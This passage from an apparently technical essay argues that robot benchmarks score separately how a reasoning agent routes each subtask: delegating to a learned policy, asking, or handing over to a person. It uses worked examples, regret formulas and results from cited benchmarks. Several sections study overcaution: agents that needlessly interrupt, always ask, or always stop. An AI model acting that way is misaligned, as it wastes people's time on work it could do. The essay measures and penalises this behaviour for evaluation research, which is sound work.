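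The clearest experiment on the interface comes from Hu and colleagues, who trained π0.5 further on a single instruction. The policy then responded less to other instructions, and the whole system's success fell from 73.3% to 32.0%, although the planner was as capable as before. A policy that ignores the agent's commands can therefore make the system fail even when the planning is good. In EBench, both policies ignore the agent's subgoals by design, so a better interface would probably raise success there, but it wouldn't by itself stop the agent from delegating half of the teacup task to a policy that is bad at it.

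The prompting results in RoboAbstention are strong evidence that reasoning models tend to act rather than decline, but the results concern faulty instructions, not the choice of who should act. EBench hints at a similar habit in delegation, since the agent's first movement command was a call to the policy in all 1,020 episodes where it had one. But the start of a task may also be the most sensible time to use the policies, because they learned from complete demonstrations and their training covers that situation best.

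The prompt's wording may also have encouraged the habit. It recommends calling π0.5 when "learned dexterity may help with grasping, alignment, insertion or other fine manipulation". An agent that follows this advice will delegate putting a peg in a hole, which π0.5 completes 10% of the time. On this task, the agent delegated 61% of the steps and succeeded in 5% of episodes, compared with 20% when it worked without π0.5.

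Three small changes to EBench, made separately and then together, would help to distinguish the explanations.

| Change | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|
| Add the success rates of the policy and the agent for each type of task | The agent delegates less where the policy is worse than it is |
| Let the agent send a subgoal to a policy trained to follow one | The agent delegates about as much, but delegated steps succeed more often |
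| Describe the policy in neutral terms and state that not calling it is acceptable | The agent delegates less on all tasks, including those the policy does well |

The first change requires no new training because Yao and colleagues have measured all of these success rates. They would have to take the rates from episodes they don't use to test the agent, to avoid giving it the answers. The second change is the most work because a policy trained only on whole tasks may not follow subgoals.

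## Why the routing decision should be measured separately

Most robot benchmarks report how often the task succeeds and leave out whether the reasoning agent chose the right route. The argument for scoring that choice separately has three premises:

1. Task success mixes planning, routing and motor skill.
2. A good decision can end badly, and a bad one can end well.
3. Routing errors differ in how much time they waste and in what would fix them.

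If all three are true, an engineer can't tell from a success rate whether an agent routes well, so routing needs its own score.

### One hundred subtasks

Suppose a robot attempts 100 subtasks. Its low-level policy has the skill for 60 of them and completes those 95% of the time. In another 20, the instruction could refer to either of two objects, and the policy succeeds 95% of the time once the person has said which one they mean. The policy lacks the skill for the last 20 and completes them only 10% of the time. As in the cup example, a failure takes 50 minutes of someone's time, a handover takes 10 and a question takes 2, and a handover always succeeds.

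Agent B delegates the first 60 subtasks, asks about the 20 ambiguous ones, and hands over the last 20, which are beyond its policy. Agent D has the same policy and interrupts just as often, but it hands over the ambiguous subtasks and asks about the last 20, then attempts them anyway. Agent E has a different policy, which completes subtasks in the last group 47.5% of the time, compared with 10% for the policy B and D share. It delegates everything and guesses what the person means.

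| | B | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot successes | 76 | 59 | 76 |
| Failures | 4 | 21 | 24 |
| Handovers | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Questions | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Minutes lost | 440 | 1,290 | 1,200 |

The robot succeeds on its own 76 times under both B and E, but it fails six times as often under E. If E kept its policy and adopted B's routing, its failures would drop from 24 to 4 and its success rate would not change.

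If a benchmark instead counted every completed subtask, including those a person finishes, B would score 96, D 79 and E 76, but a robot that handed every subtask to a person would score 100.

### How success mixes several abilities

*RoboCerebra* (Han, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) tried to isolate the upper layer by pairing different planners with the same low-level policy. It measured success as the share of required changes, such as a closed microwave door, that the robot achieved. The robot achieved 16.0% with GPT-4o as the planner and 15.1% with GPT-4o working from text alone. Even when following a correct plan written by people, it achieved only 25.2%, so the policy's weakness left little room for a better planner to make a difference.

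Han and colleagues compared five models on several abilities. A fine-tuned model was the best at judging whether a step was complete (66.8% accuracy), but it was the worst planner and had the lowest task success, at 9.3%. The researchers also fixed in advance the points at which the policy moved to its next step, so a planner gained little from being able to tell when a step was complete.

*Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026) describes a two-layer robot system in which waypoints from the upper layer, the planner, had almost no influence on the final actions because image and language signals dominated. Success in such a robot is therefore weak evidence about its planner.

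Splitting the result by step helps locate a failure. *Score the Steps, Not Just the Goal* (2025) proposes reporting a success rate for each subgoal instead of one for the whole task. However, a low score for "pick up the cup" could mean the policy grasps badly or the agent should have asked which cup.

An audit of the reasoning model's own errors is more informative. *VoLo* audits four models over 90 episodes each. More than two thirds of the errors were about whether a subtask was complete, while no model made more than nine planning errors. Work on better planning would therefore not have addressed most of the errors.

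### Good decisions that end badly

Agent E makes 40 wrong delegations, and 19 of them succeed. Three of its 60 correct delegations fail. An engineer who judged each decision by its result would count almost half of the wrong ones as right.

Real policies can also succeed despite a bad instruction. In *HiVLA* (2026), a robot's planner draws a box around the target object in the image. When the researchers shifted the box by 100%, the robot still succeeded 57.0% of the time, because its policy also received the whole image and could find the object without the planner's help.

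Chance has a similar effect. *Natural State-Prediction Accuracy can Hide Weak Controlled Responsiveness in VLA Readouts* (2026) reports two normal runs from each of 128 starting points. Both runs succeeded in 75 cases, both failed in 28, and the other 25 had one success and one failure. With only one run for each of those 25, luck would determine whether delegating looked right.

### Errors with different costs and repairs

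With B's policy and the times from the cup example, these are the expected losses from one wrong choice, compared with the right one:

| Error | Extra minutes lost |
|---|---|
| Asking before an easy subtask | 2 |
| Handing over an ambiguous subtask instead of asking | 5.5 |
| Handing over an easy subtask | 7.5 |
| Guessing at an ambiguous subtask | 21.75 |
| Delegating a subtask beyond the policy | 35 |

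Different errors also need different repairs. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) separates planning, execution and recovery errors. A planning error is a bad subgoal chosen despite adequate information, while an execution error is a reasonable intention that the low-level control fails to carry out. More demonstrations may fix execution errors, but they won't teach an agent to ask which cup the person wants.

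Suppose E's engineers train its policy until it completes the last 20 subtasks 95% of the time. The loss falls from 1,200 minutes to 725. If they fix only the routing instead, it falls to 440. If they do both, it falls to 290. If they judged by success rate, they would choose training, because the better policy raises the rate from 76% to 85.5%, while better routing leaves it at 76%.

### Hidden differences in software agents

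*DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that routing can differ greatly even when task quality is similar. Eleven language models worked on research questions, customer-service dialogues and function-calling exercises, and each could pass part of a task to another model. Gao and colleagues first ran every model on a fifth of the tasks and recorded its pass rate on seven skills. On the remaining tasks, they measured *routing fidelity*, the share of delegations that went to the model with the best record on the relevant skill. Choosing at random among the ten other models would score about 10%.

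They varied what the agent could learn about the other models.

| Information about the other models | Fidelity | Delegations scored | Research | Service | Functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | 14.2% | 339 | 40.7% | 69.5% | 53.6% |
| Hand-written profiles in the prompt | 7.5% | 227 | 39.5% | 69.6% | 53.1% |
| Test results in the prompt | 20.8% | 250 | 40.3% | 67.2% | 53.3% |
| Summaries by other models in the prompt | 15.5% | 233 | 39.3% | 69.2% | 52.9% |
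| Test results on request | 29.5% | 122 | 40.8% | 69.4% | 53.9% |

Task quality, shown in the last three columns, hardly changed, while fidelity varied fourfold. Anyone who measured only quality would have concluded that the information made no difference to the agents.

The same table weakens the case, because better routing did not produce better results. Delegation was too rare to have much effect, with at most 339 scored delegations among 4,675 tasks in each condition. The agents that could request test results also delegated much less. They sent a higher percentage of their scored delegations to the best model, but only about 36 in total, compared with about 48 for agents that had only names.

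The label "best model" is also uncertain. One model passed 9 of 11 attempts on one skill, which is compatible with a true pass rate from about 50% to 95%. Fidelity counts choosing the second-ranked model as wrong even if the top two are equally good. It also doesn't measure whether the agent should have delegated at all, which is the main question for a robot.

Gao and colleagues estimate that perfect delegation would raise success by 15 to 31 percentage points. They call this an upper limit that assumes the chosen model does as well on the whole task as it did on the relevant skill. The potential gain is probably smaller, because the best record may be partly due to luck.

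### From a table of routes to a single score

The basic record is a table that compares the chosen route with the correct one. This is agent D's, counting its first choice for each subtask:

| Correct route | Delegated | Asked | Handed over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Hand over | 0 | 20 | 0 |

A full version of the table would also have rows and columns for pausing and declining. Two error rates can be calculated from it. A *wrong delegation* occurs when the agent delegates but should have chosen another route, and a *needless interruption* occurs when it chooses another route but should have delegated. D's first choices include neither error, yet for 40 subtasks D chooses the wrong alternative to delegation. An engineer therefore has to count these wrong remedies as well. The engineer also has to log every decision, because D's second decisions, made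 after the person answers, include 20 wrong delegations.

D and E both have a routing accuracy of 60%, although their errors are completely different. D has a higher macro-F1 than E (33% versus 25%), even though it loses 90 more minutes.

*Regret* takes the size of each error into account. It is the average difference in expected cost between the route the agent chose and the best one available:

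$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[C_i(a_i) - \min_a C_i(a)\right]$$

Here $a_i$ is the route chosen for subtask $i$, and $C_i$ is its expected cost by the earlier rule. B's regret is 0, E's is 7.6 minutes per subtask and D's is 8.5. Because the formula uses expected costs, a bad decision adds the same regret even if the subtask succeeds by luck.

Regret depends on the penalty assigned to a failure, so engineers should calculate it for several values. They can also plot the share of subtasks completed against the amount of help, which doesn't require a penalty. B and D both use 240 minutes of a person's time, but B completes 96% of subtasks and D completes 79%. With the same policy, handing over 24 subtasks chosen at random would also take 240 minutes and would get 76% done, so D's choices are only slightly better than chance.

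Some single scores hide an odd price. *PACT* (2026) defines *Clarification Utility* as accuracy divided by one plus the number of questions per step:

$$U = \frac{\text{Acc}}{1 + \text{AskRate}}$$

One more question improves this score only if it raises the chance of success by more than the current value of $U$. With B's policy, delegating everything scores 0.685, so a question has to add more than 68.5 percentage points. Each of the 20 questions about ambiguous subtasks adds 47.5 points, so asking them lowers the score to 0.65, even though they take 40 minutes in total and save 475 minutes.

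*ResponsibleRobotBench* (2025) reports how often five models requested help in simulated manipulation tasks, from never for the smaller Qwen model to 26.7% for GPT-4o. On electrical tasks, that Qwen model's rate of safe success was 16% without a help option and 37% with one. Listing the option changed the model's behavior even though the model never used it, so the difference between the two rates doesn't measure the value of help.

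### How to find the correct route

All of these measures require knowing the correct route for each subtask. Engineers can design the scene so that the correct route is known, ask people to label it, or estimate it by running the policy many times.

Built-in labels are the most reliable for ambiguous or impossible requests. Told to "pick up the green cup", the robot's reasoning model should delegate when there is one green cup that the policy can lift, ask a question when there are two that differ in a way the person cares about, and perhaps refuse when there are none. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) does something similar for programming and database agents. Each task is missing three to five pieces of information, which the agent discovers as it works and must ask about separately.

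People can judge whether a request is ambiguous, but they can't tell from a photograph whether a particular policy will drop a cup. Scoring an agent against their labels can also be misleading about its judgement. *DelegationBench* (2026) tested software agents on 156 scenarios labelled by three computer-science students. A rule could match the labels well without taking into account what had changed between scenarios, and scores changed with the wording of the question.

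For competence, someone has to run the policy. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Agent Routing from Early Experience*, label the correct route between a quick language model and a slower agent by comparing their answers:

1. If only one is right, choose it.
2. If both are right, choose the faster one.
3. If both are wrong, choose the agent.

A robot needs a different third rule, because a subtask that no policy can do should go to a person or be left undone. The first rule also needs repeated runs, because a policy that succeeds half the time may be right or wrong in any single comparison.

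Twenty runs are enough to label clear cases. Suppose the threshold for delegating is 80%, as in the cup example, and the engineer labels a subtask "delegate" if at least 17 of 20 runs succeed. A policy with a true success rate of 95% gets the label 98% of the time, and one with 60% gets it less than 2% of the time. The label is unreliable closer to the threshold, where a policy with a true rate of 75% gets it 23% of the time. But that mistake wastes only 2.5 minutes per subtask, so it affects regret much less than accuracy.

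The engineer must also measure the alternatives, which means also running the policy with the clarified instruction when a request is ambiguous, and measuring how well people do when the robot hands over. One of the comparison methods in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) requests help only when it predicts that the robot would make little progress alone and that a person's intervention would produce a good enough result. The correct route for a subtask can therefore depend on who is on duty.

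### What recorded trials are worth

*RouterVLA* (Ren, Yi and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the one behind KnowNo) measured how much a few recorded trials help in choosing among policies. It used 34,752 recorded runs by 28 VLAs on 398 variants of simulated tasks, with changes such as a shifted camera or a moved object. Each available policy had four trials on each variant.

For every variant, Ren, Yi and colleagues used three trials as the record and the fourth as the test. The router picked the policy with the most successes in the record, and they checked whether that policy succeeded in the test trial. They then repeated this with each of the other trials as the test.

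| Method | Success on the test trial |
|---|---|
| One policy for everything | 46.9% |
| Most successes in three trials | 61.5% |
| Best learned model | 61.9% |
| Some policy succeeded on that trial | 73.9% |

Three trials per policy raised success by 14.6 points. The learned models also used each run's length and duration and how it ended, but their results were statistically indistinguishable from those of simple counting.

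Counting the test trial in the record as well made the apparent gain 1.87 times as large. To see why, suppose two policies each succeed half the time, and you run both once and pick one that succeeded, if either did. Scored on those same runs, your choice succeeds 75% of the time, because that is how often at least one policy succeeds. On a new run it succeeds 50% of the time, no better than picking at random.

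The last row of the table has the same problem. If ten policies each succeed 10% of the time, at least one would succeed in 65% of trials, but no router could match that rate without knowing the outcomes in advance. An engineer should therefore compare a router with the choice that did best in separate runs.

Testing every available policy three times took many runs, an average of 65.5 per variant. A revised version of the study tests only selected policies, and with six runs per variant it still reports a gain of 13.5 points over using one policy for everything.

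RouterVLA never hands a subtask to a person, so it only has to rank the policies. A robot that can hand a subtask to a person also has to determine whether the best policy is good enough. Three trials are weak evidence that it is, because a policy that succeeds 60% of the time has a 22% chance of succeeding in all three.

### If only the outcome matters

A household cares about broken bowls and wasted time, not about how the robot routed each decision. Some research also focuses on outcomes. *SWAP* (2026), for example, trains a router to choose among VLAs at every step, solely to maximise long-run task performance.

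This objection is largely right for choosing between two finished robots, provided the outcome includes failures and interruptions as well as successes. The minutes lost already show that B is better than E. Regret is also an outcome measure, since it consists of expected minutes.

Finding a routing problem from outcomes takes far more data than finding it from the routing decisions themselves. Suppose one agent wrongly delegates 5 subtasks in every 100 and half of those 5 fail, while another agent hands all 5 to a person. The share of subtasks that get done differs by only 2.5 points. Detecting that difference reliably takes roughly 1,200 subtasks per agent, compared with about 150 if the engineer counts wrong delegations directly. Labelling takes extra runs, but the labels can be reused for every agent that uses the same policy.

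Outcomes also depend on the particular combination of agent and policy. An engineer who replaces E's policy can't tell from the old success rate whether the agent will route well with the new one.

A separate score can also improve the outcome. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* trained agents to ask better questions by rewarding question quality, and the agents then completed a larger share of their tasks. DecisionBench shows that better decisions don't always lead to better outcomes, so a benchmark should measure both. *Assistance Without Interruption* (2026) already does this for robots that help people with household tasks. It separately measures how often the robot picks the right action and how many steps this saves the person.

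### When the policy improves

A correct route can become wrong after retraining. If B's policy learned to complete the last 20 subtasks 95% of the time, handing them to a person would become a needless interruption, with a total regret of 150 minutes. Retraining can also make a monitor unreliable. Chen notes in the AEGIS model card that the probe works only with the policy it was trained on and needs refitting for any other.

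The solution is to store the scenes and instructions and, for each new policy, remeasure the labels that depend on its competence. Labels for ambiguous requests mostly stay valid, because better motor skill won't reveal which cup the person wants.

Labels that change with the policy can even improve the test. An engineer can run the same agent with two policies, each time giving it the current policy's record of past success. The agent should change its route only on the subtasks where the correct route changed. An agent that has learned to hand every subtask involving a peg to a person will fail when the policy is good at pegs.

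### Agents that always ask

RoboAbstention rewards an agent that always stops. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* prevents this with Ask-F1, which combines the share of missing information that the agent asks about with the share of its questions that were necessary. In the 100-subtask example, an agent that asked every time would ask about all 20 ambiguous requests, but only 20% of its questions would be necessary, so it would score 33%.

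That penalty depends on the mix of subtasks. If half of them were ambiguous, the same agent would score 67%. A test therefore needs plenty of valid instructions, in roughly the proportion the robot will meet in use.

Regret also penalises constant asking. Asking about all 100 subtasks and then attempting them loses 1,300 minutes, more than any of the three agents. Handing over everything loses 1,000 minutes, less than D or E. This ranking is correct, because with these times the household would be better off without a robot that routes like D or E. Every comparison should therefore include "always hand over" and show the number of subtasks the robot completes by itself next to its regret.

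### Still images and moving robots

Showing a model a photograph and asking what it would do is much easier than letting it control a robot arm, but its answers may not match its behaviour. Every model tested in *DelegationBench* stopped to ask the user less often when it was acting than when it was judging a proposed action. The models were software agents, so the gap could be larger or smaller for robots. It would still be unwise to rely on a reasoning model's answers to predict whether a robot will stop.

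Offline accuracy can also improve while success falls. In one comparison in *Natural State-Prediction Accuracy can Hide Weak Controlled Responsiveness in VLA Readouts*, the average error in predicting a trajectory fell from 38.8 to 30.7 mm, while successful runs fell from 106 to 52 out of 128. The two conditions also required different movements, so the better predictions did not necessarily cause the failures.

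A photograph also leaves out decisions that arise only once the arm is moving, such as whether to pause when a mug slips. Closed-loop runs, in which the robot's actions change what it faces next, include those decisions. But two agents that choose differently at the first step face different scenes at the second, which makes their later decisions hard to compare. In simulation, an engineer can save the state at each decision and run every available route from there. Differences in the results then come from the route and from chance, and repeating the runs averages out the chance.

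*AgentGate* (Cheng, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a router for software agents that first decides whether to call an agent, plan with several, reply directly or stop for safety reasons, and only then fills in the details. A robot test could score asking a person for help in the same two stages, first whether the robot should have asked and then whether the person could answer the question usefully. The test would also need someone to play that person.

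### A specification for an adequate test

| Part of the test | Requirement | Problem it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Mostly valid, with the rest spread across pausing, asking, handing over and declining | An agent that always stops scores well |
| Scenes | The same sentence in scenes that need different routes | The agent goes by the wording alone |
| Unlisted problems | Some kinds of fault that the prompt doesn't mention | The agent follows a checklist |
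| Options | All five routes, and a person who is sometimes slow or mistaken | Handing over always looks safe |
| Policies | At least two, with different strengths | The agent never has to consider competence |
| Labels | About 20 runs per route from the same starting state, separate from the scored runs | Luck inflates the result |
| Scored runs | Closed loop, with decisions before and during movement | The agent stops in theory but not in practice |
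| Comparisons | Agents that always delegate, always ask or always hand over | A poor score looks respectable |
| Results | The full table of routes, regret at several failure costs, robot successes and minutes of help | One number hides the type of error |

With 200 subtasks and two policies, measuring competence at 20 runs each takes 8,000 runs. That is modest for a simulator, since Lai and colleagues made over 470,000 attempts in theirs. On a real arm, at a minute per run, it would take 133 hours. Engineers can shorten this by stopping once a policy has failed a subtask four times, because 17 successes out of 20 are then no longer possible and the label is settled. For a subtask that the policy completes 10% of the time, this usually takes four or five runs.
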